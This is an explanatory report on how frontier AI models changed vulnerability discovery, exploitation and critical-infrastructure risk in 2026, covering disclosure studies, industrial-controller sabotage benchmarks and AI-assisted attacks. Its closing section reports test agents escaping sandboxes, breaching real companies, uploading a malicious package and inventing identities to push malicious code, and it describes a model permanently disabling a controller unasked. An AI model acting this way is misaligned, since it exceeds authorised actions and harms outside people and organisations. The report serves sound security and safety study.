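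Anthropic had too few reviewers, so it sent more findings without review. Its OSS Scanner service does this only for projects that ask, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Unverified findings carry no 90-day deadline, and a project can leave at any time. But each report still shifts the checking from Anthropic's paid contractors to the maintainers.

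Some projects find this arrangement worthwhile. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports the widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, even the unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A working exploit attached to a report lets an engineer confirm the flaw immediately. The curl project benefited less. After 45 findings yielded five low-severity vulnerabilities, Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part.

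Better models have in one respect made more work for curl's maintainers. Until early 2026 the project received many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, which it could close quickly. Stenberg writes that those reports have almost disappeared and that accurate ones now arrive in much larger numbers. The maintainers cannot ignore these, because if they refuse to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will assign one. Many of the new reports concern combinations of settings that no real user is likely to choose, and the AI-written text often runs to hundreds of lines.

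Many Glasswing partners also use models to propose patches. In the November batch, a few suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the patch. Each new patch then leads to more reports, because researchers feed published patches to their own models to look for similar mistakes in nearby code.

On October 26 curl changed its rules to cope with the workload. It now handles low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start, and keeps only high and critical ones secret until it has a fix. Stenberg hopes more people will help with the public ones, and concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to use them. He described the main maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit.

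curl is better placed than most volunteer projects, since Stenberg works on it full-time and sells support to companies that use it. Paying customers kept their support during the July pause, so a worried company could have signed a contract to be sure of help. None did.

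## Have attacks increased since these models appeared?

Attackers exploited more software flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but nobody has shown how much of the rise is due to AI. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk (2026) linked public records of flaws, repairs and attacks, and found no measurable change in the number of exploited flaws among the large companies that received Mythos Preview first.

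### Why a comparison group is needed

Almost every count of software flaws rose in 2026, and AI was not the only reason. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to organisations clearing backlogs of CVE records, more advisories from projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the growing amount of software. A company with Mythos Preview would probably have disclosed more flaws in 2026 even without it, so comparing the company's totals before and after April would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the model.

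Mosk instead measured how much faster disclosures grew at companies with access than at companies without it, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a company with access goes from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while a company without access goes from 10 to 15. The effect of access is then

(90 / 30) / (15 / 10) = 2

so access doubled disclosures, although the company's own total tripled. The method works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model.

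The data cover all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in a Chinese national database. Mosk matched each flaw to the company whose product it affects. Catalogues from CISA and VulnCheck supplied the date on which exploitation first became known. The group with access consists of the eleven launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May.

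The main comparison group is 267 Chinese companies. Anthropic's terms bar companies under Chinese control from using any of its models, so none of them could have joined Project Glasswing later. Other companies may have joined in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations without naming them. Mosk therefore used 26 large non-Chinese companies, such as Oracle and Intel, only as a check, and ended that comparison in May.

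### Disclosures more than doubled

Mosk estimates that disclosures by the companies with access grew by a factor of about 2.2 (0.784 on a logarithmic scale) relative to the Chinese companies in the six months after the launch. The companies with access had averaged 29 disclosures a month each, and the estimate adds about 36. High-impact flaws grew by a factor of 2.5. Flaws credited to the companies' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per company to 32, which is the best sign that the companies were finding new flaws and not just publishing old reports.

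Mythos Preview probably explains only part of the increase in disclosures. The Chinese companies also could not use Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to the public in February. When Mosk separated the effects of the two models, disclosures rose by about 57% from February and by a further 63% from the launch of Glasswing. Measured against the large non-Chinese companies, the increase was only about 40% and could more easily be due to chance. But that comparison covers only two months after the launch, and most of the growth came later.

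Mosk found no slowdown in repairs of flaws from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers and records the date of each report. The results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also shipped fixes as quickly as before.

The estimate covers only flaws that the companies had already fixed and disclosed. It implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 companies, far fewer than the ten thousand serious flaws that Glasswing partners had reportedly found in the first month. Many of those flaws could still be unfixed, like the open-source findings in Anthropic's backlog.

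Outside researchers, who often earn a reward for each flaw, now had to compete with the companies' AI-assisted teams. Mosk followed 7,237 such researchers who had found at least one flaw published in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about 2.4 times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They were as likely as before to be active in any given month.

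Part of that decline may have begun before Mythos Preview, because these researchers' reports to the Glasswing companies were already declining gradually during 2025. But overall, reports to the companies from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited finds in 2024.

### A smaller share, but the same number

The table gives the study's results on attacks, including the share of the Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited before the launch and how much that share fell relative to each comparison group.

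| Exploited | Compared with Chinese companies | Compared with large non-Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | 1.4%, down 0.9 points | 1.6%, down 0.6 points (could be chance) |
| Within three months | 1.7%, down 0.8 points (could be chance) | 1.9%, down 1.2 points |
| By the day of publication | 1.2%, down 0.8 points | 1.4%, down 0.9 points |

In the last row, the share of zero-days fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese companies and about 60% relative to the others. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established" because the group that had access included only 13 companies.

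Even a real decline in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit would not necessarily mean fewer attacks. Suppose a company discloses 100 flaws in one period and 250 in the next, and attackers exploit an average of 1.4 in each period. The share falls by 60%, from 1.4% to 0.56%.

This seems very close to what happened. Mosk counted flaws directly, which gives large companies more weight, and found that disclosures grew by a factor of about 3.1 relative to the Chinese companies. With no change in attacks, that growth alone would cut the exploited share by 1 − 1/3.1, or 68%. The measured one-month share fell by 65%. Mosk reaches the same conclusion from the number of exploited flaws, which did not change relative to the large non-Chinese companies, and calls the effect "dilution".

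Dilution weakens both falling shares as evidence that attackers are doing worse. It does not affect the results on the growth in disclosures, the speed of repair or the movement of researchers, because none of these divides attacks by disclosures. Even allowing for dilution, it is reassuring that there is no evidence that attackers used the many additional flaws the companies published.

A public forecasting system gave those flaws about the same chance of exploitation as earlier ones. Public exploit code for the companies' flaws grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Some of that code may be worthless, since Mosk dates it partly by when somebody created a GitHub page for it. Peterson (2026) explains in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's reviewers reject such pages most often because they contain no exploit.

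Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws to exploit. If so, the result may not last, because a model that builds exploits would increase that capacity.

The study also cannot show that defenders found flaws before attackers would have. If they had, the number of zero-days in these companies' products should have fallen, but it did not. A fall might take longer to appear, since attackers had probably prepared most of the summer's zero-days before April.

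### How large a rise could the study have missed?

Mosk writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks on these companies' products but not a moderate change. That holds for all flaws exploited within three months, where the estimate and its standard error give a 95% range from 68% fewer to 38% more. For N-days alone, the range is much wider:

e^(−0.225 ± 1.96 × 0.659) ≈ 0.22 to 2.9

The data are therefore consistent with almost three times as many exploited N-days. Anthropic's April tests also gave the most reason to worry about N-days.

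The choice of companies also complicates the comparison. Anthropic picked firms whose software the rest of the economy depends on, and these firms may have increased their security spending for other reasons. Their disclosures had not been rising faster than those of the Chinese companies before 2026, which makes this less likely. Five companies also account for about two thirds of the Chinese flaws, and the two largest contributors, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers.

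Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened these rules after April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the effect of Mythos Preview would look larger than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Disclosures about Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193, and more independent researchers received credit for them.

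The comparison of attacks is weaker than the comparison of disclosures because it is based on few cases. In the twelve months around the launch, the catalogues list only eight of the Chinese companies' flaws as exploited within three months of publication, compared with 59 of the Glasswing companies' flaws. Attacks on Chinese products also become known much later, typically 175 days after publication.

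Finally, Mosk had no data on how quickly customers installed the fixes. Tenable, a security company, reports that in Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, the median time organisations took to patch rose from 32 days to 43. Customers can therefore be exposed for longer even if a software maker repairs flaws as fast as ever.

### The worldwide count in 2026

The number of published flaws has risen worldwide. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by November 13. Another tally stood at 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (The Star, 2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier.

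VulnCheck describes the exploited share as stable at about 1.4%. That sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a growing total is a growing number:

1.4% of 50,000 = 700
1.4% of 100,000 = 1,400

At the Glasswing companies, a falling share concealed a steady number of exploited flaws. Here a steady share conceals a rising one.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*. Exploitation therefore grew more slowly than disclosure, but it still grew. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* counted 884 flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025, or 2.4 a day. By November 13, the figure for 2026 was 1,363, or 4.3 a day, a 78% increase in the daily rate.

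Most of the increase seems to have come since the end of June. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, which leaves 868 for the next four and a half months. That would be a rise from 2.7 a day to 6.4. The two totals may not be fully comparable, because VulnCheck could have learned about spring attacks in the autumn or started watching more sources. If they are comparable, most of the rise came after Glasswing's early months, on which Mosk's count of attacks depends.

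Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts far fewer exploited flaws but also shows growth. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group recorded 141 from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.6 to 17.6, or about 67%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the increase at almost 100%, presumably because it compares different periods.

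Zero-days contributed to the increase Google reported, rising from about 8 a month to 11. That pace would produce 132 in a year, compared with the 100 that Google Threat Intelligence Group had earlier counted in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. If the monthly totals include zero-days, the remaining flaws, which attackers exploited only after a patch was available, rose from fewer than 3 a month to between 6 and 7. Google's researchers raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits more quickly.

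The rise may also have causes unrelated to AI. Exploitation was increasing before Mythos Preview existed. Rapid7, another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Website-management software accounted for a third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's figures for early 2026, a larger share than in the past.

One frequently quoted statistic does little to show whether attacks have increased. By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI tools, or 1.3%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation. But the statistic covers only flaws found with AI, so it omits attacks in which someone used a model to exploit a flaw that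 a person discovered.

### Are attackers getting faster?

The evidence on whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster is mixed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200 per half-year, and the share they exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

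The median can get shorter even if attackers work no faster. When the number of new flaws rises sharply, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers are recent, so the typical exploited flaw will be younger. It would be better to track all the flaws published in one month and count how many of them had been exploited after 7, 30 and 90 days.

VulnCheck and Google also disagree about zero-days. Google found an increase, but VulnCheck's percentages and totals imply that the number of flaws attackers were using by publication day fell from about 128 per half-year in 2025 to about 116 in the first half of 2026. The results may differ because Google's figures run to August, or because Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was available.

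Attackers can move fast when a flaw is attractive. Early in 2026, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an outsider run commands without a password. Markovic reports that one group was exploiting it within four days of its publication and five more within a week. The case fits Rescorla's warning about publishing flaws, though it does not show that these attackers used AI.

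Attacks begin even sooner when exploit code is public. Cornelißen reports that the security company CrowdStrike found 88% of attacks using such code began within 48 hours of its appearance. If the code came out with the patch, an organisation that took the median 43 days to patch would have been exposed for about 41 of them. In June, CISA issued rules requiring US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

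### Criminals and governments with AI-found zero-days

By December 2026, attackers had reportedly used AI to find or exploit a zero-day in at least two cases. In the first, which Google announced in May, a criminal group had an exploit for a widely used open-source computer administration tool. The exploit let the group skip the second step of a two-step login. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and that Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch.

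Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence was the code, which was formatted like a textbook example and included a severity score that the model had apparently invented. The reason the attack failed is less clear. Google said its discovery may have prevented the attack, and SiliconANGLE reported that the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered it.

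The second case came in November. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported that hackers with suspected links to China had used AI agents to exploit an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program for marking up medical images. The agents took full control of a university's server. No fixed version was available at the time of the report. This case went further than the May one because the attack succeeded, but only one server is known to have been compromised.

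Neither case shows that attackers had a model as strong as Mythos Preview, because cheap public models were already able in the spring to find serious flaws.

There is wider evidence of attackers using AI on known flaws. Also in November, Google described a set of AI agents that wrote exploits and launched them in real attacks without human input. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, says the flaws already had patches, which makes them N-days. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that government-backed groups and criminals were adopting AI more widely.

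State-backed hackers from China, North Korea and Russia had been using AI to look for flaws since at least May, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. There may be other cases that Google hasn't seen.

### What could hide a rise in attacks

Attackers try to keep zero-days secret, so the ones that work best are the least likely to be in any catalogue. If a group used a model to find ten zero-days in May 2026 and attacked a few targets carefully, the attacks might not show up in the figures for years, judging by how long the flaws in RAND's collection stayed hidden.

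All these catalogues also count flaws rather than victims. If criminals use one flaw against ten organisations in 2025 and another against ten thousand in 2026, the count for each year is one. AI could therefore greatly increase the number of attacks without raising these counts, by helping more people use the same exploits. Some attacks involve no catalogued flaw, such as those that exploit a mistake in a company's private software or use a stolen password.

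Attackers can hide their use of AI even more easily than the attack itself. Google recognised AI's role in the May exploit partly by the invented severity score, which a more careful criminal would have deleted.

The counts can also overstate a rise. Security companies are looking harder for exploitation than they were a year ago, and some use AI to do it. A catalogue that adds a source of reports will record more exploited flaws even if attackers have changed nothing.

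Better records could help distinguish between these possibilities. A network of vulnerable-looking decoy servers, kept the same from year to year, would measure the number of attacks and not just the number of flaws, because the servers log every attempt to break in. When a company learns of a zero-day, it can search its old network logs to find and date earlier attacks that used it but went unnoticed. Mosk can extend the study's fixed periods as new data arrive. If the number of zero-days in the Glasswing companies' products fell during 2027, that would be the first good evidence that early access had kept flaws from attackers.

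To learn how much AI contributed to attacks, investigators would need records from the attackers or from the companies that supply the models. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor how people use their strongest models and could match that activity to known attacks. Nobody has such usage records for open-weight models.

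## Could these models disrupt power, water, hospitals or banks?

An attacker who breaks into a computer must take further steps to cut off a town's water. In 2026 researchers showed in laboratories that AI models can perform most of these steps, including the last ones, where a controller drives equipment into a harmful state. No model is yet known to have carried out an entire attack on a real power or water system, from first entry to a lasting outage.

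### From a flaw to an interrupted service

Suppose a gang wants to cut off a town's water. A flaw in the utility's email software lets the gang into the office network. It then has to reach a separate network of industrial controllers, the small computers that read sensors and operate pumps and valves. It must work out which of several hundred stored values controls the pump it wants to stop, then change that value in a way that the plant's protections don't undo. The town also has water in its tanks and staff who can turn valves by hand, so the gang has to keep the pump off for longer than the stored water and manual work can maintain the supply.

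Each step has some chance of success once the gang has completed the one before. With invented numbers:

| Step | Gang alone | Gang with a model that understands the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the office network | 50% | 50% |
| Reach the controllers | 40% | 40% |
| Understand the process | 10% | 80% |
| Cause the effect | 50% | 50% |
| Outlast the tanks and manual operation | 30% | 30% |
| All five | 0.3% | 2.4% |

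The model makes success eight times as likely by helping with the step the gang was worst at. A perfect tool for getting into office networks would only have doubled the chance of success, to 0.6%. So a model's skill at finding flaws, which most of the tests measure, may matter less to a water utility than the model's knowledge of pumps.

### Reaching the controllers

The clearest evidence of what models can do comes from attacks on ordinary computer networks. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in all 12 runs, although it started inside the network and nobody was defending the network. Earlier, Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", the seven-step industrial attack from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, in three of ten attempts.

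In October the consulting firm Booz Allen published tests on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that leading models met every objective in eight scenarios, found other routes when something blocked them and moved physical equipment. They reached the control network just over 16 minutes after a break-in at the edge of the network, sooner than most organisations would have met to discuss a response. But a plant that different contractors have extended for thirty years is less orderly than a laboratory, and the result applies only to the company's own scenarios.

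The best-documented real attempt was less successful. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and had Anthropic's Claude explore it. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, draws on more than 350 files from the attack, mostly AI-written scripts. Within hours, Claude noticed a server that connects the office network to the control systems and correctly explained why it was valuable. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems and little knowledge of them. Claude then tried to guess the server's password and failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever entered the control network.

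Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, but make those systems easier to notice. That conclusion describes what its investigators had seen real attackers do with models from early 2026 or before, while Booz Allen's result describes what newer models can do in a laboratory. The two findings are compatible, and may differ only because attackers need time to catch up.

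Some utilities leave controllers reachable from the internet, so many attackers don't have to cross an office network first. In the summer of 2026, suspected Iran-linked hackers attacked water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they changed passwords and left operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems, and some operators briefly suspended water service or had to deal with sewage floods. A model that finds zero-days adds little to an attack on an exposed controller, but it could help attackers reach many more of them. US agencies warned in August that attackers were already using AI-generated scripts against exposed Siemens controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026).

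### Knowing what the equipment does

Two attacks on Israeli targets show why attackers have needed to understand the industrial process they want to disrupt. At a food producer, an intruder changed the settings of a refrigeration system so that it destroyed its own compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The other attack used malware called ZionSiphon, which was meant to sabotage water treatment and desalination plants but deleted itself before doing anything. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that expertise explains the different outcomes. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but choosing one that will wreck a compressor requires a refrigeration engineer's knowledge.

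The argument fits the food producer well but ZionSiphon less well. ZionSiphon failed because of an ordinary programming mistake and because its developers had not finished the part that would change the plant's settings. Current models are very good at finding and fixing such programming mistakes, so some past attacks may have failed because of problems that attackers can now solve with AI.

Models may still be less capable with industrial equipment than with browsers. If Mythos is weakest on specialised software, as the April essay on Schneier on Security suggested, then without expert help it would be least dangerous where a failure would do the most harm. But a disgruntled refrigeration engineer could supply the missing expertise, and would no longer need to be a good hacker.

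In Monterrey, by contrast, the attacker got the industrial knowledge from the model. But models may still be weak on specialised systems, because recognising a well-known type of server from its manufacturer's documentation is much easier than understanding how one particular plant behaves.

The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial targets, without carrying any out. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the models received information about the targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective, in 2,520 attempts. Three of the models that Frenos considered most advanced produced a successful plan about 90% of the time. Three others in that group did so 17.9% to 31.9% of the time, less often than the best foreign open-weight model, at 36.2%. The best American open-weight model succeeded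 5.2% of the time.

Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check or explain this odd ranking. Refusals could account for some of the low scores. A plan that looks right in writing may also fail when a controller behaves unexpectedly. But Frenos used fairly simple supporting software and thinks better tools would have raised the scores.

### Holding a process in a harmful state

The most informative test of the later steps, *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), connected four real commercial controllers from different manufacturers to computer simulations of four physical processes, such as heating a liquid or keeping tanks at the right level. Each controller read simulated sensors and sent commands back, as it would in a plant. An AI agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, but not the controller's communication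 method, its program or the meaning of its stored values. The agent had an hour and 100 actions, with no human help.

The goals required more than a brief disturbance. In the heating process, the agent had to keep the temperature above 130°C for 30 seconds. The controller forced cooling above 135°C, so turning the heat up as far as possible would fail. A separate program checked each attempt against network records and the state of the simulation, and ignored the agent's own claims of success.

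Five models made 48 attempts each:

| How far the attempts got | Number |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 240 |
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process depends on | 137 |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

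In most failed attempts, the agent either never managed to read anything from the controller (98 attempts) or changed a relevant value without achieving the goal (62 attempts). An agent that could read from a controller could nearly always write to it.

GPT-5.5 did far better than the other models, succeeding in 38 of its 48 attempts (79%). Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Claude Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. GPT-5.5 reached the goal in 38 of the 40 attempts in which it changed a relevant value, compared with 37 of 97 (38%) for the other four models together. So when GPT-5.5 failed, it was usually because it did not make contact with the controller, and seldom because it misunderstood the process. It was also inconsistent, succeeding at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and process but all three times with only nine.

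The agents read data from two of the controllers in nearly every attempt, but from each of the other two in only 12 of 60 attempts. This is consistent with Schneier's argument, which predicts that models know some manufacturers' equipment better than others'. Zhou and colleagues can't rule out that other differences between the controllers explain the gap, because they had only one of each.

In a further comparison, agents that received more detailed readings from the process reached the goal in 64.0% of the attempts in which they changed a relevant value, compared with 44.2% for agents that received fewer. Hiding sensor readings from intruders may therefore make sabotage harder, even after they have reached a controller.

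These results do not show that GPT-5.5 could sabotage four real plants in five. The agents started with a connection to the controller, which would be hard to get in a well-run plant. The simulations were simplified, and 30 seconds in a harmful state does not necessarily break a machine. But other rules made the test harder than a real attack. The agents were not allowed to alter the controller's program or settings, and Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures. GPT-5.5 is also considerably weaker than the Astra models OpenAI released in the autumn.

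More realistic tests need equipment that few AI researchers own. Anthropic has given the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory access to Claude for such tests, and the laboratory contributed physical equipment and expertise.

### The controller that Claude destroyed

The agents in *PLCBench* used the controllers' ordinary functions and did not need a software flaw. Exploiting a flaw in a controller is harder, because the controller's software is secret and the attacker can barely see what happens inside it. In September 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout asked Claude to adapt an exploit they had for one controller to a similar controller from the same manufacturer.

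Claude succeeded with a great deal of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the flaw and could crash the controller but not take control of it. The researchers then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, told it where to look, helped it read the controller's software and corrected it when it followed false leads. The final stage took eight and a half hours of work over several days and cost $536. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed the researcher "to focus on what to exploit and how".

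Forescout conceded that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI. But Opus 4.6 came out in February and had almost never built an exploit unaided in Anthropic's tests, so this experiment is weak evidence of what Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra could do. Gaining control was the expensive part of the work. Claude then needed only 12 minutes to write two different working programs for the controller.

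When the researchers asked for something more ambitious, one of Claude's attempts permanently disabled the controller, which they had not asked for. This weakens the idea that attackers' ignorance of industrial equipment protects it, because an attacker may accidentally break a machine they don't understand. Sabin makes a similar point about whole plants, where unexpected network traffic can upset industrial systems, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service.

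### How long would the service stay down?

If an attacker changes a setting, the disruption lasts until somebody changes it back, and the interruptions at the American water utilities were brief. Destroyed equipment has to be replaced. The food producer's new compressors did not match the old ones, so its engineers had to rework the entire system. Large pumps and transformers can take much longer to replace than compressors.

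Manual operation can partly replace disabled systems. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, reports that only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Many of the others could presumably continue with reduced service. An industry coalition that wants more spending on industrial security publicised the figure.

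Still, two days is a short time to rebuild a control network after an intrusion. The tests of AI models offer little evidence about this last step, because holding a simulated tank at the wrong level for 30 seconds does not show whether a model could interfere with repairs or return after staff believed they had removed it.

### Why is it so hard to repair these systems?

Even a free patch can fail to reach a machine. When the power company asked curl's developers to replace its old copy of the library, that copy was in a Windows system folder, but Stenberg explained that another program had put it there, not Windows. A replacement built with the wrong options would almost certainly crash that program or make it misbehave. If the program's supplier has gone out of business or stopped maintaining it, there may be nobody to ask for a safe replacement.

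An office can risk an update crashing a program on a Saturday morning, but a power company may not know whether the program only prints invoices or passes readings to the people who balance the grid. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual constraints on critical infrastructure: it runs continuously, leaves little time for testing and depends on old systems. Sabin adds that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing an upgrade can interrupt service.

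A plant that can install patches only during its yearly maintenance stop waits an average of six months to install each one. If attackers develop exploits faster, the plant is exposed for only slightly longer. But if exploits become cheaper to develop, attackers can use more flaws during those months, including flaws in equipment that was once too obscure to be worth attacking.

Keeping controllers off the internet and separate from the office network protects such a plant more than faster patching could. It also works against attackers who don't need a software flaw. In Monterrey, a sensible password was enough to stop Claude, although a stronger model might have looked for another way in.

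### Hospitals and banks

Attackers can stop some services without understanding any machinery. In 2021 criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's business computers. They had not reached the pipeline's controls, but the company still halted fuel deliveries to much of the eastern United States for several days. Hospitals are especially vulnerable because doctors need records, test results and appointment lists. In 2017 the WannaCry malware spread through English hospitals using a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and thousands of patients lost their appointments.

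To carry out an attack like that, a model needs to take over a network of ordinary computers, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. The attack would not require knowledge of infusion pumps or scanners. Disrupting hospitals is therefore probably closer to what models have already demonstrated than disrupting power, water or banks. There is much less evidence from actual attacks. The AI agents that exploited medical-imaging software in November took over a university's server, and there is no sign that they interrupted anyone's treatment.

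Banks also run on ordinary computers, but they generally spend more on security. JPMorganChase had access to Mythos Preview from the start, while smaller banks had to wait, and European financial authorities asked for wider access. The delay also matters to other banks, because one weak bank can endanger others.

The main danger for a financial system is that many banks fail together. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of an outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same month is less than one in a million. Now suppose all 100 rely on one supplier's payment software, and the supplier has a 1% chance of an outage that month. The average number of bank outages is the same, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 banks have one at once. Thapa and colleagues describe this kind of shared dependence as a way for failures to spread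 between organisations that look separate.

A model good at finding flaws in widely used software makes the second situation more likely to matter. It also makes repair more efficient, because one patch from the supplier protects every bank that installs it. There is little public evidence about whether models can disrupt a working bank. One benchmark in Epoch AI's index has models steal simulated money from financial programs, but a real bank also has staff who look for strange payments, and it can often reverse them.

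### Break-ins by models under test

The laboratory results don't show whether models can get past whatever defences real organisations have, but several developers found out by accident in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI's case was the first to become public. During a cybersecurity test in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). METR later investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

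Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models entered real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on recklessly. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people's programs could have downloaded it. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

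Meta and Google had similar cases. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported that a Meta model had hacked one company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

AISI's own tests went wrong too. On July 28 it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took action against real people and organisations while trying to solve a security exercise. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent invented false identities and tried to persuade a real maintainer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters. It had also given the agents nearly impossible tasks and had not told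 them to leave outsiders alone. It believes no real harm resulted, but could not be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

These incidents are strong evidence that models can break into some ordinary companies without a person choosing the target or guiding the attack. This answers one objection to the cyber ranges, that a simulated network might be easier to break into than any real one. It is much harder to estimate how many companies are at risk, because an agent on the open internet can try many companies and will probably get into the ones with the weakest security. An agent that broke into three companies had a success rate of 1% if it tried 300 and 75% if it tried four, and readers can't tell which from a report that names only the successes.

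It is also unclear how well defended most of the affected companies were. Hugging Face is a technology company that depends on engineers, so it was probably not an unusually easy target. A small manufacturer or a rural hospital would probably be no better defended.

The limited harm is only partly reassuring. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for information about a test and had no reason to delete files or demand money, so the incident does not show what a criminal could have done with the same access. It also does not show that the agents could have stopped the company from working, which would have required disabling its backups as well as its servers.

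None of these break-ins is known to have reached the controls of a power or water system. But they do point to a danger that the five steps leave out by assuming the attacker wants to cause an outage. An agent searching the internet for something else could come across an exposed controller and send it commands to identify it. Forescout's experiment shows that such commands may be enough to break the controller.

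## Who gets to test a model before release, and on what terms?

Nearly all outside testing of the strongest American models happens under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have such agreements with government institutes in Britain and the United States, with nonprofits and with private firms. Since June 2026, developers have also had the option of a further review under a presidential order. The table compares these arrangements.

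| Who tests | Which version | Safeguards | How long | Who decides what is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Pre-release and later versions | Off when it measures hacking ability | Four days for GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI writes its own reports; developers' rights unconfirmed |
| US CAISI | Pre-release versions | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
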